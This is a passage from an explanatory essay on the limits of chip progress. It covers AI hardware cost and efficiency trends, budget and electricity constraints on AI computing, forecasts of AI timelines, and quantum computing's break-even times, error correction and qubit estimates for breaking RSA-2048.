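Performance per chip has doubled about every two years, although transistor density has grown more slowly. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds growth of 36 percent a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Performance has risen faster for developers who could switch to numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives growth of about 60 percent a year since 2015.

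Comparing two Nvidia chips shows where such gains come from. Epoch AI's figures for price and performance per dollar imply that the Blackwell Ultra of 2025 performs about 7.6 times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as the H100 of 2022 does with 8-bit numbers. The transistor counts and areas given earlier allow a rough estimate of how much each source contributed to this gain.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share | Can designers repeat it? |
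|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much silicon per package | 2.0 | 34% | Yes, but cost and power rise too |
| Higher transistor density | 1.3 | 13% | Yes, more slowly than before |
| More arithmetic from each transistor | about 1.5 | 19% | Partly |
| Numbers half as long | 2.0 | 34% | Hardly |

Shorter numbers make chips faster. A multiplier for 4-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one for 8-bit numbers, and each number takes half as much memory and wiring to store and move. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed. Neural networks can use shorter numbers because small rounding errors tend not to change the result much. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which by that rule makes chips up to eight times faster. A number needs at least one bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4.

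Specialised units let a chip do more arithmetic per transistor. A general-purpose processor fetches and decodes an instruction for each small step, which can take more energy than the arithmetic. AI chips have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, so they use less energy on handling instructions and fetching numbers.

Hadshar reports that Cotra treated specialisation as a one-off gain over five to ten years. That is right for the step from general-purpose processors to chips that mostly do block multiplication, but designers can still specialise further if the algorithms stabilise. *Transformative AI and Compute* contrasts AI with Bitcoin mining, in which chips perform one fixed calculation and can be extremely specialised. A chip built that narrowly for one kind of neural network would be useless if researchers moved to another.

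Adding silicon and power has no such one-time limit, but it makes each package more expensive and harder to cool. The Blackwell Ultra uses twice as much power as the H100. Doubling silicon and power together raises performance per chip but not per watt, and it raises performance per dollar only if the larger package costs less than two smaller ones.

Data movement can also limit AI's speed. When a trained model produces text, the chip may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, and improvements in either can raise useful output without denser logic.

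### Performance per dollar and per watt

Since 2023, the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49 percent a year after inflation, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The range probably understates the uncertainty, because the data cover only three years and one big change of chip generation. Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, the doubling time has been about 2.5 years, which matches Cotra's assumption.

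Prices also depend on profit margins. By late 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI prices the Google chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's large margin. A company that designs its own chips can therefore make a one-time cut in its computing costs without any progress in physics.

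Epoch AI reports that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year and doubles every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since improving by 40 percent a year would double efficiency in about two years, and doubling every 2.7 years means improving by 29 percent a year. Epoch AI's example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, an improvement of 32 percent a year.

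If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate of the efficiency ceiling in about 2043. Under the less favourable assumptions about wires and voltages, efficiency could improve only 15-fold over the H100, and chips would reach that limit in about 2033. Some of the past improvement came from computing with shorter numbers, so even this slower rate may be hard to maintain.

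### What happens when budgets stop growing

The strongest reason to expect slower improvement in chips to slow AI is that spending on computing cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. If its spending grew fourfold each year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by 2029, or around 8 percent of US economic output.

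Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends in training computation, cost and power to continue through 2030, and its overview of AI chips refers to projected training runs of a hundred billion dollars that year. Another year of 3.5-fold growth would bring the cost to $350 billion, which is slightly over 1 percent of US output and about the most Cotra thought anyone would spend on a single project. So even if the projection to 2030 is right, there is little room for the same growth afterwards.

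The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the computation used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the share it needs of what a year's new chips could do running for a year doubles annually. At that rate, the share would rise from 1 percent to 100 percent in less than seven years.

Once budgets stop growing, all further growth has to come from more computation per dollar. The table shows a scenario in which training computation grows fivefold a year for three more years, and then spending and running time stay flat for seven.

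| Doubling time of computation per dollar | Growth in the last seven years | Growth over all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years, the rate since 2023 | 17-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 2.5 years, the rate since the early 2010s | 7-fold | 870-fold |
| 6.5 years, the recent rate for logic density | 2-fold | 260-fold |

The last row assumes that the cost per operation falls in proportion to the increase in chip density. If the cost per transistor stays flat, even that gain disappears unless designers get more operations out of each transistor.

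The first and last rows differ by a factor of about eight, which is a lot for a forecast of the 2030s. But spending growth at today's rate would produce the same difference in less than two years. A ten-year forecast therefore depends about as much on when budgets level off as on the future of chip technology.

Past forecasts of when rising costs would end this growth have been too early. *On AI and Compute* describes an argument by Ryan Carey, made when the computation used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months. Computation per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so Carey expected costs to prevent even companies the size of Google from keeping up that pace beyond about two and a half years. Growth did slow, from about elevenfold a year to fivefold, but spending kept rising for much longer than he expected.

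### Electricity as a limit

Companies that buy more AI chips also need more electricity to run them. Epoch AI finds that the power used by each dollar's worth of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at similar rates. Electricity use therefore grows almost as fast as spending on chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware contributed only about a fifth of the growth in computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. In a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI also found that the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year from 2019 to 2025.

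The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly twice the 485 terawatt-hours of 2025. It attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities, which is about 390 terawatt-hours, equal to a constant draw of 44 gigawatts.

This leaves room for much less computing than current trends imply. Suppose AI facilities used an average of 20 gigawatts in 2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's rough estimate of tens of gigawatts of capacity. Another 44 gigawatts by 2030 would increase their power use 3.2-fold. If chips became 3.6 to 5.4 times as efficient over the same five years, total AI computing could grow 12- to 17-fold. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate for new chips, it would increase almost 100-fold.

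Either growth in AI computing power will slow well before 2030, or the agency's projection is too low. The agency points to slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, which more investment could ease. But developers can build quickly when they have power. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and that the largest known one already has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

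If electricity becomes the main constraint, leakage and supply voltage will affect AI computing power more than transistor density does. A denser chip that uses as much energy per operation as before would then not increase the amount of computing a data centre can do.

### Better algorithms and earlier dates

Better algorithms are the main reason to think that slower improvement in chips will not slow AI much. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, they will add more than twice as much growth, on a logarithmic scale, as the recent improvement in computation per dollar. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the cost of using AI. The price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. Growth of 49 percent a year in performance per dollar would account for only 17 to 25 percent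 of that fall on the same scale, so most of it came from better algorithms and competition between suppliers.

This progress may depend partly on hardware. Researchers have to test new algorithms, and the benefits of some improvements appear only in large models. If computing grew more slowly, researchers could run fewer large experiments, and algorithms might improve more slowly too. The threefold rate comes from years when the computing available to researchers was growing rapidly.

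Newer forecasts also allow for AI that does some of the research itself. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added this to Cotra's method, which moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work) from 2053 to 2043. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox then put Epoch AI's measurements of computing and algorithms into Davidson's model and got 2030.

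In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If it arrives that early, the long-term limits of transistors will have almost no effect on the date, because developers would train it on chips that already exist or are close to production. A14, the first generation after N2, comes later than 2027 on imec's roadmap. Chip limits would still affect how many copies of the AI could run at once, and at what cost.

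Such AI might also improve the chips. Gains could come fastest from design, such as circuits that need fewer switches per operation or layouts with shorter wires, because a factory can make a new design on its existing machines. A new transistor or material takes longer because engineers have to make it, measure it and raise its yield on wafers that take months to process. No AI could lower the 60-millivolt limit of a conventional transistor at room temperature, but the efficiency estimates leave room for large gains within that limit.

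## What the limits mean for forecasts of quantum computers

*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) finds that only a few kinds of problem fit the common expectation that quantum computers will take over from conventional, or classical, ones as Moore's law fades. Quantum computers run much more slowly than classical computers, and *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) describes this as unlikely to change. A quantum computer can therefore finish sooner only by taking fewer steps, and for most problems nobody knows how to achieve that.

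### What a qubit does

A qubit is a physical system with two states, labelled 0 and 1, such as a current that can flow either way around a superconducting loop. Unlike an ordinary bit, a qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of both states. Each state in the combination has an amplitude, a number whose size squared gives the probability of reading that state. Reading the qubit ends the superposition and leaves a 0 or a 1.

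Describing 50 qubits takes 2^50 amplitudes, over 10¹⁵, but reading the qubits yields only 50 bits. A quantum computer therefore can't try every answer at once and read out the right one. A useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers add up, and this works only if the problem has a suitable structure.

RSA encryption is secure because nobody can find the prime factors of a very large number with a classical computer. Shor's algorithm of 1994 finds them from a repeating pattern of remainders. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4, which are 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number, the period is far too long to find step by step, but a quantum computer can put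 all the exponents in superposition and use cancellation to find the period. Choi and colleagues estimate that a classical processor would need about 10¹⁶ years to factor a number of that size.

For most searches the gain is much smaller. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, a quadratic speedup, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better unless the problem has structure it can exploit. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, therefore expect quantum processors to be specialised devices that work alongside classical ones, as graphics processors do.

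### Why tunnelling does not make a chip quantum

Tunnelling is a quantum effect that grows as transistors shrink, but it does not turn a classical chip into a quantum computer. An electron that tunnels from source to drain only adds to the leakage.

A small circuit with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads stores a 1 at 0.7 volts as a charge of about 440 electrons. These electrons constantly interact with each other and with the vibrating silicon around them. Any interaction that carries away information about whether the bit is 0 or 1 destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence. Logic gates also push every voltage back towards the level for 0 or 1, which makes classical chips reliable but would destroy a qubit's superposition.

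In superconducting qubits, pairs of electrons tunnel through a thin insulating layer without losing energy, in a circuit cooled almost to absolute zero and shielded from its surroundings. Making a transistor smaller provides neither the shielding nor the precise control that make this circuit a qubit.

### How long a run must be before the quantum computer wins

Suppose a classical computer needs N² steps to solve a problem and a quantum computer needs N. If they perform r_c and r_q steps per second, their runs take N²/r_c and N/r_q seconds. These times are equal when N = r_c/r_q, so the quantum computer wins only on runs longer than

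r_c / r_q² seconds

If a classical computer runs 10¹³ steps per second and a quantum computer runs 10⁴, the break-even time for a quadratic quantum speedup is 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Each doubling of classical speed doubles this time. The table shows the effect of ten years of classical progress if the quantum computer does not improve.

| Classical speed doubles every | Break-even run after ten years |
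|---|---|
| Never | 28 hours |
| 6.5 years, the recent rate for logic density | 3.4 days |
| 2.5 years, AI computing per dollar since the early 2010s | 19 days |
| 1.7 years, AI computing per dollar since 2023 | 68 days |

If classical computers stopped improving, the break-even time would stop rising, but it would not fall. Faster quantum hardware would lower it by the square of the improvement in speed, so a quantum computer that became 41 percent faster would offset a doubling of classical computing speed.

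When a quantum computer has an exponential speedup, progress in classical computers hardly changes the problem size at which the quantum computer becomes faster. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the classical computer needs eⁿ steps and the quantum computer needs n³, but the classical computer runs a million times as many steps per second. (Their caption gives 2ⁿ, but the numbers fit eⁿ.) The quantum computer is faster once n exceeds about 23. Making the classical computer 100 times faster raises that threshold only to about 28.

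Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated how long a computation must run before a quantum computer with error-corrected superconducting qubits catches up with a classical one. Their basic operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. It takes about 170 microseconds, while a classical processor does a comparable operation in a third of a nanosecond. If each step of the algorithm needs only 100 Toffoli gates, the quantum computer catches up with a single classical core after 2.4 hours. But problems with quadratic speedups usually split easily among many processors, and catching up with 3,000 cores takes about a year. An error-corrected quantum computer would probably need thousands of classical cores itself to interpret its error checks.

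Babbush and colleagues also examined simulated annealing, a method that looks for good solutions by making random changes. For a problem with 512 variables, one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer (t_q) and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core (t_c). If the classical computer needs N^d steps where the quantum one needs N, and parallel processors make it S times faster, the break-even time is

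t_q × (S × t_q / t_c)^(1/(d − 1))

| Speedup | One core | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this problem. The other rows show how much a stronger speedup would help.

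Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared one classical chip with a hypothetical future quantum computer of 10,000 error-corrected qubits. They gave the quantum computer several advantages, such as gates that take only 10 microseconds and can act on all qubits at once. It would still do only 10,500 16-bit multiplications a second, against 195 trillion for Nvidia's A100 of 2020. The formula above then gives a break-even time of about 20 days. The H100 of 2022 is about three times as fast as the A100, so one generation of classical chips raised the break-even time to about 65 days.

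Hoefler and colleagues' quantum machine would also read data 10,000 times more slowly than the classical chip, which rules out most problems with large amounts of data. They conclude that chemistry, materials science and code-breaking are promising uses. They expect no advantage from current quantum algorithms for weather simulation or for many proposed ways of training machine-learning models.

Choi and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that a classical computer does a million steps in the time of one quantum step, so Grover's algorithm is faster for searches of more than a trillion items. A classical processor doing five billion steps a second would finish a trillion-item search in 200 seconds. This break-even time is so short mainly because they compare single sequences of steps, while Hoefler and colleagues count everything a large chip does in parallel and get a ratio of about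 50 billion instead of a million. Choi and colleagues also point out that loading a trillion items takes about as long as searching them classically, so the quantum computer is faster overall only if it can search the same data many times.

### Counterparts of Moore's law for qubits

Rose's law, named after a founder of the Canadian company D-Wave, is the prediction that the number of qubits on a chip will double about every year. D-Wave's chips went from 128 qubits in 2011 to more than 5,000 in 2020, doubling every 1.7 years on average. The next generation had slightly fewer qubits but better connections between them. These machines are annealers, a type of analog quantum computer for which no practical method of error correction exists.

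Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum laboratory, proposed a much faster law than Moore's in 2019, in which quantum computers gain on classical ones at a doubly exponential rate. The reasoning is that doubling the number of qubits squares the number of amplitudes a classical simulation has to track. But this measures how hard a quantum computer is to simulate, not how useful it is. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that quantum computers have outperformed classical ones, but so far only on tasks that serve no purpose beyond the demonstration.

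Choi and colleagues extrapolated IBM's qubit counts to 100,000 by 2033 and 100 million by 2049, which means doubling every 1.6 years. On that trend IBM would reach 40,000 qubits around 2031, but elsewhere in the paper they give the date as 2026 or 2027. IBM built its planned 1,121-qubit chip in 2023 and then turned to smaller chips with fewer errors.

Qubit counts alone are misleading because quantum gates make errors. If each gate fails once in 1,000 uses, a calculation of 1,000 gates has only a 37 percent chance of running without an error, and breaking RSA takes billions of gates. Error correction spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits. Repeated measurements of some of these qubits detect errors in their neighbours without reading the information itself. Using more physical qubits per logical qubit lowers the logical error rate if the physical error rate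 is below a threshold, but raises it if the physical error rate is above that threshold.

Sevilla and Riedel combined qubit count and error rate in one measure. For the surface code, a common error-correction scheme on a flat grid, they estimate the number of physical qubits per logical qubit as

(4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1)²

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold of about 1 percent, and p_L is the acceptable logical error rate, which they set at 10⁻¹⁸. They assumed that breaking 2,048-bit RSA requires 4,100 logical qubits.

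| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.5% | 47,000 | 190 million |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

Reducing the error rate from 0.5 to 0.1 percent helps as much as having 12 times as many qubits. Adding qubits may conflict with reducing errors. Among machines from 2003 to 2020, those with more qubits tended to have higher error rates, though the evidence was weak for superconducting machines alone.

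### A forecast from 2020 and the machines of 2026

Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting quantum computers. They gave a 90 percent range of 2026 to 2033 for the first logical qubit by their measure. For breaking RSA-2048, the range was 2039 to 2058, with a median of 2050. They considered the method optimistic because it assumes that error rates will keep falling exponentially and does not account for the tradeoff between the number of qubits and their quality.

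Error correction arrived sooner than this suggests. In 2024, Google built a logical qubit from 101 physical ones, according to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* In October 2026, Quantinuum stored a logical qubit in 73 physical ones on its Helios machine, which uses electrically charged atoms. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) gives that logical qubit's failure rate as 0.0005 percent, or one failure in 200,000 rounds of checks.

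By Sevilla and Riedel's stricter measure, however, even one logical qubit is still far off. Helios has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 percent per two-qubit gate, which amounts to 0.03 of a logical qubit. *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that each increase in code size cut errors about 12-fold. Nine more such increases would lower the failure rate from one in 200,000 rounds to 10⁻¹⁵, roughly what breaking RSA requires, but each one takes more physical qubits.

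Counts of logical qubits can be misleading too. The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms in 2026, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that the code it used only detects errors. A computer that can't correct an error it detects has to discard the run, so long calculations would almost never finish. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes a Quantinuum trial with 12 logical qubits on 97 physical ones, which used 2,132 two-qubit gates. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts that the first practical uses will take between a million and a billion operations.

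### Fewer qubits to break the same code

While hardware was improving, better algorithms cut the number of qubits needed. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, an error rate of 0.1 percent and one round of checks every microsecond. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept these assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, though the run would take less than a week rather than 8 hours.

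The earlier method held numbers as long as the key in quantum registers and needed over 6,000 logical qubits. Gidney built on a 2024 method that replaces those numbers with their remainders after division by about 20,000 small primes. Each remainder fits in about 21 qubits, and the computer reuses the same workspace for each prime, so it needs only about 1,400 logical qubits in total. Most of them are idle at any moment, so Gidney stores 1,280 of them in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits for each logical qubit instead of 1,352. The stored qubits, the active qubits and the area that performs gates take about 898,000 physical qubits in total.

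In November 2026, Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* shortened the run to 2.7 days, still with just under a million qubits. In their circuit, two primes share each table lookup, which reduces the number of Toffoli gates to 3 billion, from 4.3 billion in their version for one prime at a time. Another of their circuits would take 16 hours with 3.2 million qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to search for circuits with even fewer gates. But Sharma and Lau find that the circuit with the fewest gates is not always the fastest, because the physical layout also affects speed.

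Other estimates are much lower because they assume different hardware. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than 100,000 qubits would be enough with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes require connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 67,000 to 102,000 atoms that lasers can move around. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) use superconducting qubits that rarely flip between 0 and 1, so the code mainly has to correct one other kind of error. Their estimate requires each qubit to go about 100 years without a flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a flip occurred about every hour, the computer would need roughly twice as many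 qubits.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid |
| Sharma and Lau | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Flat grid |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits |

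Only the first three rows are directly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a larger machine with simple connections may be easier to build than a smaller one in which each qubit needs ten connections.

On the flat grid, the estimated number of qubits needed halved about every 1.4 years between 2019 and 2025, with no change in the assumed hardware. That rate probably won't continue, because Gidney saw no way to cut the number tenfold again under the same assumptions, and the 2026 revision saved time rather than qubits. Still, the reduction undermines forecasts that extrapolate hardware progress towards a fixed target. Dividing Sevilla and Riedel's target of 16 million qubits by 18, to match Gidney's estimate, moves their median date from 2050 to about 2043.

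Going from about 100 physical qubits to 900,000 takes 13 doublings, or 26 years at Moore's revised rate and 13 years at his original one. Gidney nevertheless supports phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and banning it after 2035, because security should not depend on progress being slow. New algorithms can also weaken the encryption that replaces it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, which are the basis of some new encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found, however, that using the algorithm against those standards would take far more computation than earlier attacks.

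### Heat near absolute zero

Superconducting qubits work at about 0.02 kelvin, and most of the electronics that control them sit outside the refrigerator at room temperature. Every cable from the electronics to the qubits carries heat inwards, so a million qubits cannot each have its own cable. Engineers can put control chips inside the refrigerator instead, but then it has to remove the chips' heat as well. The table gives typical cooling power for a large laboratory refrigerator.

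| Temperature | Heat it can remove | Share per qubit for a million qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kelvin | About 1.5 watts | 1.5 millionths of a watt |
| 0.1 kelvin | About a thousandth of a watt | A billionth of a watt |
| 0.02 kelvin | About 20 millionths of a watt | 20 trillionths of a watt |

Control chips therefore usually go in the 4-kelvin stage, where nine chips like the 165-milliwatt one mentioned earlier would use up the cooling capacity. Charging a small circuit of 0.1 femtofarads to 0.7 volts takes 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. In one microsecond, the time of one round of error checks, each qubit's share of the cooling allows about 31,000 such events, but only about 15 signals along a one-millimetre wire. The energy that classical circuits use for switching and wiring therefore also limits the size of a quantum computer.

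One advantage of cooling transistors is that their minimum subthreshold swing falls in proportion to temperature. At 4 kelvin it would be 0.8 millivolts, though in practice the swing levels off at around 10. Leakage then no longer prevents designers from lowering the supply voltage to 0.1 volts, which would cut switching energy 49-fold.

Bigger refrigerators would help too. Each of the eight cooling plants at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, can remove about 18 kilowatts of heat at 4.5 kelvin, or 18 milliwatts per qubit for a machine with a million qubits. But each plant uses around 4 megawatts of electricity and does not cool the 0.02-kelvin stage.

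Computers that use single atoms as qubits avoid most of this problem, because lasers control the atoms and the electronics can stay warm, but they are slower. Webster and colleagues estimate that with a millisecond per round of checks and an error rate of 0.1 percent, breaking RSA-2048 in a month would take 9.5 million qubits instead of fewer than 100,000. Slow gates matter even more for quadratic speedups. Babbush and colleagues expect gates on charged atoms to take about 100 times as long as on superconducting qubits, which would make the break-even time 10,000 times longer, increasing it from 2.4 hours to nearly three years.
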